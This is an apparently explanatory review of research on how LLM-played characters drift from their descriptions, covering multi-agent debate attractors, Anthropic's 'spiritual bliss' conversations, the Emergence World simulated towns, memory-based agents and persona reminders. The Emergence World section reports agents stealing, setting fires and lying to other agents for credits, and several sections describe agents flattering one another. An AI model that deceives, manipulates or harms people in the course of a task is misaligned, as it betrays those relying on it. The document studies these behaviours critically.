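In the ADHD experiments, the choice of model had little effect on a single account of a working day, but a large effect on how far characters drifted over 18 turns of conversation with a neutral partner. When two characters influence each other, the result may also depend on which models play them.

### Where a conversation ends up

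In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping had pairs of agents debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. Prompts gave one agent a view in favour and the other a view against. The two agents were either copies of one model (self-play) or different models (mixed-play).

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a changing system approaches from many starting points and then stays in, as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever you drop it. In a conversation, an attractor would be a way of talking that a model settles into whatever the topic.

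They turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, which makes a debate about zoos comparable with one about taxes. They then looked at where each model's last messages lay. To test whether each model had a region of its own, they calculated a separation score:

separation = (average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings) / (average squared distance of the model's own endings from their centre)

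Suppose each ending is a single number, and model A's debates end at 0 and 2. Their centre is 1, and each ending is 1 away from it, so the denominator is 1. If model B's debates end at 4 and 6, the squared distances between the two models' endings are 16, 36, 4 and 16. These average 18, so the score is 18 divided by 1, or 18.

The score in the self-play comparison can't fall below 1, yet Ko and Geiping take the fact that all eight models scored above 1 as evidence of separate regions. If model B's debates also ended at 0 and 2, the squared distances would be 0, 4, 4 and 0, and the two models would score 2 despite behaving identically. The actual scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. For Nemotron, Grok, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus, Gemini's endings were closer on average to the centre of each model's region than that model's own endings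 were.

A better test measures whether each ending lies closer to others from the same model than to those from another model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was 0.07, which is low but higher than chance would produce. Grouping the endings by topic instead gave −0.03. The models therefore had recognisable tendencies, but their endings overlapped a great deal.

Most models didn't settle into one narrow style either. Between the first turn and the last, debates on different topics became more alike for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but less alike for the other five models, so the term "attractor" describes the behaviour of those five only loosely.

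Even without debate roles, when Ko and Geiping called both agents "discussants" and gave them no side to defend, the conversations still moved towards different regions for different models. Repeated runs also ended in similar places.

### Which model moves which

To measure a partner's influence, Ko and Geiping compared three endings on the same topic. Let a be where model A ends in self-play, b where model B ends in self-play, and m where A ends when it talks to B. The partnerward pull on A is:

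pull = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means A has not moved toward B's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the whole way in that direction. For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 384, and a is (0, 0), b is (10, 0) and m is (3, 4). The pull is (3×10 + 4×0) / 100 = 0.3, so A has moved 30% of the way. It has also moved 4 units sideways, which the pull does not measure.

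| Model | Spread of its own endings in self-play | Average partnerward pull |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Nemotron | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Some of this pull may come from chance rather than from the partner. If a model's self-play debate happens to end unusually, its next debate will probably end more normally with any partner, and a more normal ending is often closer to the other models' endings. This matters most for models whose endings vary widely, such as GPT-4.1 nano. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is easily moved is also weak because it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. The figures for Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are harder to explain by chance. Haiku had the lowest pull even though its endings varied a lot. Gemini's endings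 varied little, but it still moved more than halfway towards its partners.

Haiku shifted the endings of Nemotron, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Grok towards its own much more than they shifted Haiku's towards theirs. Haiku and Qwen influenced each other about equally. Across all pairs, two models' endings were about 24% closer together when the models played with each other (mixed-play) than when each played with itself (self-play), but partners still kept most of their differences.

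According to a judge model's ratings, Haiku often stopped arguing about the topic and commented on the conversation itself. In self-play, such comments made up about a third of what it contributed to the argument, compared with 12% for Qwen, the next highest in the main comparison. When other models debated Haiku, their share of such comments was on average 15 percentage points higher than usual. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had really tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation as well. Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o mini spread flattery instead, and one debate about school uniforms turned into an exchange of compliments.

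Although the prompts assigned opposite views, average agreement with the previous speaker across all conversations rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. In mixed-play, the reported opinions of Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents usually moved towards neutral, whichever side they had been given. Grok remained strongly in favour throughout, but the prompt may not be the reason, because Grok also leaned in favour when it had no assigned side.

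These agents had an opinion to defend but no personality, life story or way of speaking. A fuller persona prompt might reduce the influence of the model's own habits. The most likely problem for an author is that characters with different descriptions share habits because one model plays them all. If both the innkeeper and the soldier start to reflect on how well their conversation is going, the cause may be the model rather than anything in the scene.

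### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known attractor appeared in 2025, when Anthropic had copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no set task. The model's system card, a report published with its release, describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns. In at least 90% of them, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic, which had not trained the model to behave this way, called the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

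Ko and Geiping cite an explanation by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy returns its partner's positive tendencies in a slightly stronger form, just as each kind remark in the inn scene makes the next one kinder. Two copies of a model would be especially prone to this because they share the same tendencies. The explanation also fits what happened when the copies could end the conversation themselves. They usually stopped after about seven turns, after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before reaching the mystical stage.

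An assigned role did not always prevent this. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a secret criminal network and ended with short mystical verses. The lower rate suggests that a role helps, but the comparison is rough because the conversation partner and length also differed.

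A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed traces of the same tendency. In one of Ko and Geiping's debates, copies of it stopped arguing and wrote lines such as "Stillness shared". This model's debates lasted only ten turns because of the cost.

### Five towns with the same cast

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models over a much longer period, running ten agents for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents could talk, vote, write blogs, pay one another, steal, punch and set fire to buildings. They kept memories and diaries. They needed credits to restore their energy, and died if it reached zero.

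The researchers ran five versions of the town with the same ten roles, rules and starting conditions. One model played everyone in each of the first four, and a mixture of the four models played the cast of the fifth:

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
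| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary of the experiment. The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke the rules, but they neglected their own survival and all died within a week.

These are large differences for towns with identical prompts, but a crime isn't necessarily a departure from an agent's description. Each role came with a paragraph on its behaviour and goals. The "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict, with "physical confrontations" among the suggested methods, so a mediator who punched someone may have been following its persona prompt quite well. The "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. Under the general instructions, punching or intimidating others would raise an agent's influence, but violence was a crime.

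By the same reasoning, the peaceful Claude town may have had low fidelity in some respects. The prompt told every agent to think critically and not simply vote for everything, yet 98% of votes were in favour. This figure somewhat exaggerates the agreement, because a proposal passed as soon as seven of the ten agents supported it, and the other three may never have voted. Even so, a successful conflict mediator should have caused more disagreement.

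The experiment is also weaker evidence about slow drift than its length suggests. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the agents had time to develop distinct personalities. But in the Grok town, the intel specialist punched the conflict mediator within hours of the start, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

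Gemini is a more plausible case of drift. A classifier that searched every action for violations counted about 33 a day in the Gemini town's first five days and 73 a day in its last five, while the number of agents stayed the same. But the classifier also counted mentions of earlier crimes, which would become more common as crimes accumulated.

### Was it the model, the role or the company?

The "risk researcher", an agent called Kade who is supposed to take risks that others avoid, appeared in every town. Akkil and colleagues point out that Kade broke the rules in 0.07% of actions when played by Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6% when played by Grok in the Grok town. They conclude that rule-breaking depends on the model rather than the role. But the other agents also changed between these two cases:

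| Who played Kade | In a town with only that model | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 1,826 actions | 3 of 4,122 actions (0.07%) |
| Grok | 3.6% of actions | Not tested |

Comparing the single-model towns also fails to separate the effect of the model playing Kade from the effect of the agents around him, because Claude's Kade lived among nine other Claude agents and Grok's among nine other Grok agents. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the mixed town with Grok playing Kade.

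The top row does keep both the model and the role the same. Emergence AI suggests that Claude agents can learn bad behaviour from their neighbours, since they broke rules in the mixed town but not in their own. The numbers are too small to show this. At the mixed town's rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, with about a one in four chance of none. Kade's three violations also belong to a single dispute. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade responded by threatening her once and stealing from her twice. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we don't know whether Kade would have taken revenge there too.

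Grok's behaviour changed much more. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. They committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, where the higher rate would have produced about 105. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a mostly law-abiding population. Two of the mixed town's ten agents, both played by Gemini, committed 91% of its violations, yet elsewhere in the paper they describe the town as having a "high-violation majority".

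The roles may explain part of the drop. The 4.6% covers all ten roles, while in the mixed town Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intel specialist. Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, both of whom took part in the first fights in the Grok town.

Retaliation could explain much of the rest. In the Grok town, punches led to threats and thefts, which led to more of the same. Suppose that Grok agents start x fights, and that each violation provokes g further ones on average, with g below 1. The total is:

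total = x + xg + xg² + … = x / (1 − g)

With 10 fights and a g of 0.9, there are 100 violations, but only 10 if nobody hits back. Grok agents could therefore commit a tenth as many violations among different agents, even if they were just as ready to start a fight. An author who moves an aggressive character into a calmer cast might see the same effect without any change in the character.

The evidence that the model matters is still fairly strong. The Claude and Gemini towns had the same roles, rules and number of survivors, but one had no recorded crimes and the other had hundreds. These towns can't show how much of that gap comes from the individual agents and how much from the way they reacted to one another.

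### Orderly but dishonest

The Claude town, however, had the most confirmed deceptions of any town, with 18. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. The classifier flagged possible lies, and Akkil and colleagues checked them against the ledger and other records. The table leaves out 11 more flagged actions in the Claude town, in which agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments to see how the others would react.

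This ranking is less informative than it looks. The researchers counted a lie told to five agents as five cases, and all 29 flagged actions in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also had much more time to lie, since all ten survived. They had 18 cases in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while the Grok town had 4 in about four days, or roughly one a day.

The two Claude agents in the mixed town had no confirmed deceptions. If their neighbours had made them behave worse in general, one might have expected them to lie more there. This could easily be chance, with only two agents and so few episodes, but it is another reason to be careful with the idea that they learned bad behaviour from their neighbours.

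The Claude agents would rank as the best behaved if only violence counted, and the GPT-5-mini agents as the most honest if only confirmed lies counted, although they did very little before they died. An author choosing a model for a character has to test the behaviour that matters for that character.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times, but each figure comes from one run that they chose as representative. They report that the general outcome was the same across runs but don't publish the spread. A single early punch or fire could change a whole town, so the ten agents in a run are not ten independent tests of a model. The researchers therefore don't present the results as a ranking.

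Some of the counts also disagree. The company reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper gives the number of fires Flora set as 56 in one place and 28 in another. Errors of this size would not erase the contrast between no crimes and hundreds, but they might erase smaller differences.

The models were mostly cheaper versions because running ten agents for 15 days takes a great deal of computing. Grok also ran without reasoning. The contrast between Claude and Grok may therefore partly reflect model size or settings rather than anything typical of the companies' products. All four models now have successors.

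The prompt told each agent which model it ran on. A model's training text can include descriptions of that model or its predecessors, and an agent that is told its model's name may act as those descriptions suggest. The researchers could test this by telling a Grok agent that it runs on Claude, and a Claude agent that it runs on Grok.

Emergence AI builds autonomous agents for businesses, and it argues from these results that such systems need formally verified safeguards, meaning software mathematically proven to enforce certain rules. Dramatic failures support that argument, but the company has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the results. According to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), a second season with the same characters and roles began on 29 June 2026, with Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models added.

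### Testing the model in a smaller scene

An author can separate the influence of a character's model from that of its partner's model with only two models and four versions of a scene. Suppose raters score how well the innkeeper fits her description, from 0 to 100, and these are the averages over many runs:

| | Soldier played by model A | Soldier played by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Innkeeper played by model A | 80 | 70 |
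| Innkeeper played by model B | 60 | 30 |

The innkeeper scores 75 on average when model A plays her and 45 when model B does, a difference of 30 points. Switching the soldier from model A to model B lowers the innkeeper's average score from 70 to 50. This drop is 10 points when model A plays the innkeeper and 30 points when model B does. If the author had compared only the two self-play versions, in which one model plays both characters, the gap would have been 50 points, and the author could have mistaken all of it for the effect of the innkeeper's model.

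In a run that lasts for days, each character also builds up different memories, which can affect its behaviour after the model has changed. The author could test this by switching the innkeeper to another model halfway through, keeping her memories, and comparing her with an innkeeper the new model has played from the start.

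## Can a character's own memories change who it is?

A character in a long run needs a memory outside its context, because the record of what it has seen and said soon becomes too long to fit. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gave its characters a context of 65,536 tokens, which would hold about 800 turns of the inn scene. Even when the record fits, most of it is irrelevant to the present moment and may distract the model. The software therefore stores the record elsewhere and puts only selected parts of it into the context. For example, the agents in Emergence World kept memories and diaries over their 15 days. A character with such a memory acts on both its description and a changing selection from its own past.

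### A town that ran on stored memories

Many later systems follow a design by Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They put 25 characters, played by GPT-3.5, in a simulated town called Smallville and ran it for two days of game time. Each character had a memory stream, a growing list of short sentences with the time when the software stored each one and the time when it last used it. Most were plain observations, such as that the refrigerator was empty. Before a character acted, the software scored every memory:

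score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, reaching 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The software rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them up and puts the highest-scoring memories into the context until it is full.

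Suppose a stranger knocks at the inn after dark, and the innkeeper's context has room for only two memories:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A late traveller turned out to be a midwife | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| The soldier paid his bill as promised | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Thieves robbed the inn twice last winter | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The robberies matter most to her, but they aren't selected, so the model writes her reply from a prompt containing two reassuring memories. If the robberies were in her persona prompt, they would always be in the context. In Smallville, a character's description had much less protection than a persona prompt would have given it. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each character, and the software split it into statements that became the character's first memories. The software also summarised each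 character from its memories and used the summary in later prompts. Park and colleagues expected both the summary and the character's behaviour to change as new memories were added.

Characters also drew conclusions from their memories, a step called reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model read the latest 100 memories and proposed three questions about them. The software retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model wrote down what it inferred from them. These inferences also went into the memory stream, so later reflections could build on earlier ones. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, though they only ever passed each other. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

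The last part of the design was planning. When the model chose Klaus's next action from only his background and the time of day, he ate lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00. Park and colleagues therefore had the model sketch each day in five to eight blocks, then divide the blocks into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plans also went into the memory stream, and a character could change them when something happened.

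Park and colleagues tested the design by having 100 people watch a replay of a character's life and rank interview answers by believability. They converted the rankings into ratings similar to those used in chess. The full system scored 29.9, the version without reflection 26.9, and the version with only observations 25.6. Answers by human crowdworkers scored 23.0, and those by characters without any memory 21.2. The raters could read the character's memories, so an answer that fitted those memories could rank high even if the character had moved away from its original description. The result therefore shows that memory makes characters more believable, but not that it keeps them faithful to that description.

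### How Isabella came to like literature

Park and colleagues report several kinds of failure, some of them lapses of memory. One character, Tom, remembered that he should discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure whether there was a party. Another character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, which she can only have got from the model's training text. As characters learned about more places, some began to have lunch in the bar, which was meant for evenings. Of the twelve characters who heard about the party, five came. Four of the others said they were interested when interviewed, but they never made plans to go.

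Other failures affected the characters' personalities. They were too polite. One wife, for example, greeted her husband formally and ended their chats by telling him how good it had been to talk. They were also too cooperative. Isabella's neighbours suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for her party, and though neither suited her, she rarely refused a suggestion. Her interests also changed over time, and when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

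Park and colleagues suspect that post-training made the characters so agreeable. The first version of the software also used a single writer for both sides of a conversation, which may have made agreement more likely. Memory could then have made the effect of a polite reply last. Once Isabella has welcomed a Shakespeare reading, the conversation enters her memory stream, and the software can retrieve it when she plans the party and again when she reflects. Each time, it adds new sentences about literature to the stream. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which makes it easier to retrieve again. No one reran the town without the neighbours' suggestions, so this explanation is untested. An agreeable model might have said yes to a question about literature even on the first morning, before the neighbours had suggested anything.

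### Characters who rewrite their own profile

In Smallville, new memories could outweigh a character's description, though nobody had decided that they should. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) made such changes explicit by letting characters edit their own profiles. Its 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert with too little water and die if they run out. Each has a profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. At every time step, or tick, the prompt includes both the original profile, which never changes, and a current profile, which the character can edit only when it reflects. It reflects once the importance scores of its new memories add up to a set threshold.

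The main experiment had nine runs of up to 300 ticks, three at each of three levels of water loss. The characters added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 (24%) were promises not to deceive themselves. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader, resolved not to use spiritual language to hide her will to power. Hale, a water trader, revised his profile five times in one run and ended up describing himself as "capable of self-deception".

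In a separate experiment, Ng and colleagues varied the threshold for reflection, with a single run of 40 ticks for each value:

| Threshold | Revisions | Average tick of the first revision | Characters alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Characters with a lower threshold revised their profiles more often and sooner, but this follows almost directly from the rule. To reach 150 even once in 40 ticks, a character has to record memories worth 3.75 points per tick on average, while 1 point per tick is enough to reach 40. The number of survivors also varied, so the characters did not have equal time to reflect. An author can use the threshold to control how often a character reconsiders its profile, but eight revisions in total are too few to show whether it also affects what the character writes.

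Ng and colleagues warn against reading these edits as moral growth under hardship. A profile is a self-report, and the software doesn't make a character obey the boundaries it lists. The researchers did not test whether behaviour changed after a revision. The software logs every action, so one could count how often Seraveth waits before and after she promises not to pass off inaction as strategy. Hale never completed a trade in the run with his five revisions. This gives no sign that the new profile changed what he did, but it doesn't prove he was insincere, because a trade needs two neighbours to submit exactly matching offers in the same tick.

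The instructions may also have encouraged the edits. They tell each character that it may come to see things differently and deliberately revise who it is, and they end with "become whoever you become". Showing an original self next to a current one also suggests that the two will grow apart. The reflection prompt, however, discourages edits by stating that most reflections change nothing. The net effect is unknown because Ng and colleagues have not yet run a version that hides the original profile.

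Deaths also distort the sample. In the one set of runs with published survival figures, 3 of the 25 characters survived the mildest water loss and none survived the other two levels. Hale died before he could reflect in six of his nine runs. Only characters who lived long enough could make edits, and they may differ from the rest in where they started or how they behaved.

There was also no run without assigned character profiles. If characters in such a run also promised not to deceive themselves, we could attribute the promises to the model rather than to the profile of a cult leader in a desert. There is some reason to expect this, because in the debates that Ko and Geiping studied, a Claude Haiku model often stopped debating to question the conversation itself.

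Even the direction of change depends on how one counts the boundaries. With the mildest water loss in the same set of runs, the seven ruthless characters ended with nine more boundaries than they began with, which suggests they became kinder. But after Ng and colleagues merged near-duplicates and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in boundaries that protect other people was one.

### Giving one character another's past

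Researchers can measure the effect of memories directly by swapping them between characters while keeping the persona prompts the same. Alisch and colleagues did this in a world of 50 characters who posted, chatted and sent private messages on three invented social platforms. A Qwen model played all the characters. Each had a fixed persona prompt and wrote its own memories. In one run, the researchers added a 51st character with a strongly authoritarian persona. The software saved a complete copy of every character at set times, so the researchers could alter and question the copies without disturbing the running world.

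Each copy went through 40 tasks that produced 105 scores for personality and behaviour. These place a character at a point x in a space of 105 dimensions. With c for the centre of the ordinary characters and a for the authoritarian character's most distant reading, the measure is:

distance = |x − c| / |a − c|

A character at the centre of the ordinary group scores 0, and the most extreme authoritarian reading scores 1. In the first pair, the ordinary character with authoritarian memories scored 0.66, and the authoritarian character with ordinary memories scored 0.64. The researchers then repeated the exchange with 19 more ordinary characters. These are the averages, with all twenty pairs in the two middle rows:

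| Persona prompt | Memories | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The unaltered ordinary and authoritarian characters are 0.711 apart. Giving an ordinary character the authoritarian memories raises its distance by 0.417, or 59% of that gap. Giving it the authoritarian persona prompt raises the distance by 0.380, or 53%. The memories have the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.02), but the two effects are similar in size, and neither the persona prompt nor the memories alone determine the result.

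The measure records how far a character is from the ordinary group, but not in which direction. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with the ordinary centre at (0, 0) and the authoritarian character at (10, 0). A character at (3.6, 4.8) would be 6 units from the centre and score 0.6, though it would have moved only 36% of the way towards the authoritarian character and even further sideways. This is less of a concern because the altered characters lie between the originals on a two-dimensional map of the real scores, but the map leaves out most of the 105 dimensions.

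The result also doesn't cleanly compare the effects of personality and experience, because the authoritarian character chose what to remember and put it in its own words, so its memories contain a good deal of its persona. An anxious innkeeper and a cheerful one could serve the same guests and write down quite different things. Researchers could separate the events from the character's way of telling them by having a neutral narrator write up the same events and transplanting that version instead.

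Alisch and colleagues also put altered characters back into the running world, this time after swapping their recent conversation history as well as their memories. By then the authoritarian character had fallen silent. An ordinary character given its memories and history took no action on the platforms for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy took 49 actions. In the reverse swap, the authoritarian character took 4 actions instead of none. The characters wrote down some reasoning before each decision, and in every case the vocabulary was closer to that of the character whose past they had received than to their own.

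Another swap involved two active characters, Leonard and Jacquelynn. With Leonard's past, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages in a day, compared with 53 without the swap. Mary, a regular contact of Leonard's, sent him no messages instead of 574, and sent Jacquelynn 30.

In these live runs, the transplanted past affected behaviour far more than it had in the 40 tasks, but memory may not be the main reason. The recent history was in the context, and a model that reads page after page in which its character does nothing is likely to continue that pattern. The persona prompt still had some influence. When the researchers exchanged only the prompts of Leonard and Jacquelynn, the characters' level of activity shifted about as much as it did in the exchanges of memories and history, but their choice between public posts and private messages hardly changed.

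All twenty pairs involve the same authoritarian character, in one world and with one model, so the near-even split between persona and memory may not hold for other characters. If it does, an author who rewrites the innkeeper as trusting after a month at the inn should expect her behaviour to change only partly, because her suspicious memories from that month would still influence her replies.

### When is a changed character still believable?

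A character that never changes can be as wrong as one that drifts. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), a paper from a company that builds long-running characters, describes a failure called self-locking. The software feeds the model the character's past and the model produces more of the same, so the character keeps returning to the same places, problems and half-made decisions. When eight models each simulated 40 days of a character's life, 79% to 88% of the events on average repeated a broad theme, depending on the model. Real lives are repetitive too, so these figures would need to be compared with human ones to show that the characters repeat themselves too much.

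Psychologists distinguish a trait, which is a person's usual level of something, from a state, which is the level on a particular day. An even-tempered person can have bad days without becoming a different person. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, built a test on this distinction. They created 300 invented employees from published personality statistics and had one model write an account of six working days for each. Other models then answered as the employee at the end of each day, rating the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety within it.

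In repeated measurements of real people, the ICC is the share of the variance that lies between people rather than between one person's days. With σ for the overall standard deviation:

- spread between people = σ × √ICC
- spread from day to day = σ × √(1 − ICC)

For the four states in the test, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is about 0.75. If the total standard deviation is 1, people's usual levels have a standard deviation of 0.87, and one person's daily scores vary around their own level with a standard deviation of 0.5. Of the 34 models with complete results, 26 came close enough to the human figures for this split between and within people.

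The simulated employees' traits also related to their states in the expected direction in 84.3% of cases. For example, more conscientious employees should be more engaged. The employees had good and bad days about as often as real people, but a day's events had very little effect on that day's ratings. Within one employee, the correlation between events and ratings was about 0.05, while published studies of people report 0.20 to 0.70.

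Larger models did no better on this measure. Some of the weakness may come from the accounts rather than the ratings, because the first model had to turn numbers such as workload into a story, and the story may not have fully reflected them. The raters also had no memory system and never talked to one another, so the test doesn't show how experience accumulates. But it does provide a standard for characters with memories, which is that a change should follow from events and be in proportion to them.

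Suppose a rater scores the innkeeper's trust in strangers from 0 to 10 every evening for four weeks. In week 2, a guest proves who unbolted her back door, and her persona prompt allows this to make her less suspicious. The scores are weekly averages:

| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Do daily scores follow events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Yes |
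| Self-locked | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Development | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Drift | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | No |

The averages for development and drift are identical, so only the last column distinguishes them, and with current models its correlations may be too small to distinguish from random error. That error is roughly 1/√n for n evenings, or 0.19 over four weeks. A real person's correlation of 0.4 would be just detectable in that time, but a correlation of 0.05 would take about 1,600 evenings to detect.

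It is faster to rerun the weeks from a saved copy of the innkeeper, once with the proof and once without it, as one would rerun a single scene. Any growth in trust that occurs in both versions is drift.

The author can also test whether the change depends on her memory of the proof. In a copy from week 4, the author can delete that record and every later reflection that mentions it, then have a stranger knock after dark. If she asks for coins again, she had been trusting people because of what she learned. If she pours the drink anyway, the change came from something else, perhaps four weeks of friendly conversation.

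## What keeps characters to their descriptions over a long run?

When an author finds the innkeeper pouring free drinks at turn 40, the easiest fix is to show the model the innkeeper's description again. The author can also train the model to stay in character, or let another agent or program code decide about the drinks.

### Showing the description again

Leins and colleagues ran the most thorough test of reminders, the experiment in which simulated students with ADHD lost most of their symptoms by turn 28. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played two students, one with strong symptoms and one with moderate symptoms. Each model played each student 25 times in each of six conditions, for a total of 1,200 conversations. At a checkpoint after every four turns, all four models rated those turns on 18 symptoms without seeing the student's description.

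In one condition, the students got no help. The other five used three kinds of text:

- **Reminder:** "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt", followed by a request to continue in a way that naturally reflects it.
- **Reinjection:** the complete persona prompt, introduced as a reminder.
- **Behaviour-specific instruction:** two to four new sentences from a separate model, the monitor. It received the persona prompt, the latest four turns and a table comparing the student's current score on each symptom with the score in the first four turns.

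The software inserted the text as a user message that began with the word "System". The student's model received it for one reply only, and the friend's model never received it. The fixed schedule inserted it after turns 8, 16 and 24. The adaptive versions could insert it after any checkpoint from turn 8 to turn 24, but only if the student's total had moved at least 4.3 points from its starting level.

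| Help given | Score, turns 1–4 | Score, turns 25–28 | Change per checkpoint after turn 8 | Decline slower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

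Every kind of help slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Over the five checkpoints after turn 8, a student without help lost 12.0 points (2.39 per checkpoint), while one with specific instructions lost 1.6 (0.32 per checkpoint), or 87% less.

That figure leaves out the steep fall before turn 8, when no student had yet received help. Over the whole conversation, students without help lost 19.9 points and those given specific instructions lost 7.7, or 61% less. The instructed students lost about 6 of their 7.7 points before the first instruction. This suggests that starting earlier would be worthwhile, though the experiment didn't test it.

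The effect of repeating a description also fades quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by 0.8 points on average across the intervals that contained a reinjection and fell by 5.2 across those that didn't. The 5.2-point average includes the early fall, which was about 8 points for students without help, but scores still fell by nearly 4 points in each of the other two intervals. The student's improved replies stayed in the conversation, so having a few good replies of its own to imitate was not enough to keep it in character.

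More frequent repetition seems to help. In a follow-up, students received the text after every checkpoint from turn 8 to turn 24. At turn 24, they scored higher than students on the original schedule, by 4.6 points with reinjection and 3.4 points with reminders. By turn 28, when both groups had just received the text again, the difference for reinjection had almost disappeared.

Leins and colleagues did not try repeating the description before every reply. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their much smaller models to stay in the role each time they wrote a line, but they still often broke character. A real system message, if the interface allows one partway through a conversation, might also have more effect than a user message labelled "System".

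Waiting for signs of drift before intervening gave no overall advantage over the fixed schedule (p = 0.77) and saved no effort. The early fall was usually larger than the 4.3-point threshold, so the software intervened at most opportunities, a median of five times with reminders and four with reinjection. A higher threshold would mean fewer interventions but would let the character drift further before the software intervened.

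Repeating the full description worked slightly better than the short reminder, by 0.28 points per checkpoint. For students with moderate symptoms, the reminder was not clearly better than no help. For a character such as a mildly suspicious innkeeper, it is therefore probably better to repeat the whole description than just to tell the model to remember it.

### Better characters or better scores?

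The specific instructions did far better than anything else, but the experiment favoured them because the monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. If the student had stopped interrupting, the monitor could ask for an interruption, which would raise the next rating whether or not the student had become a more convincing person with ADHD.

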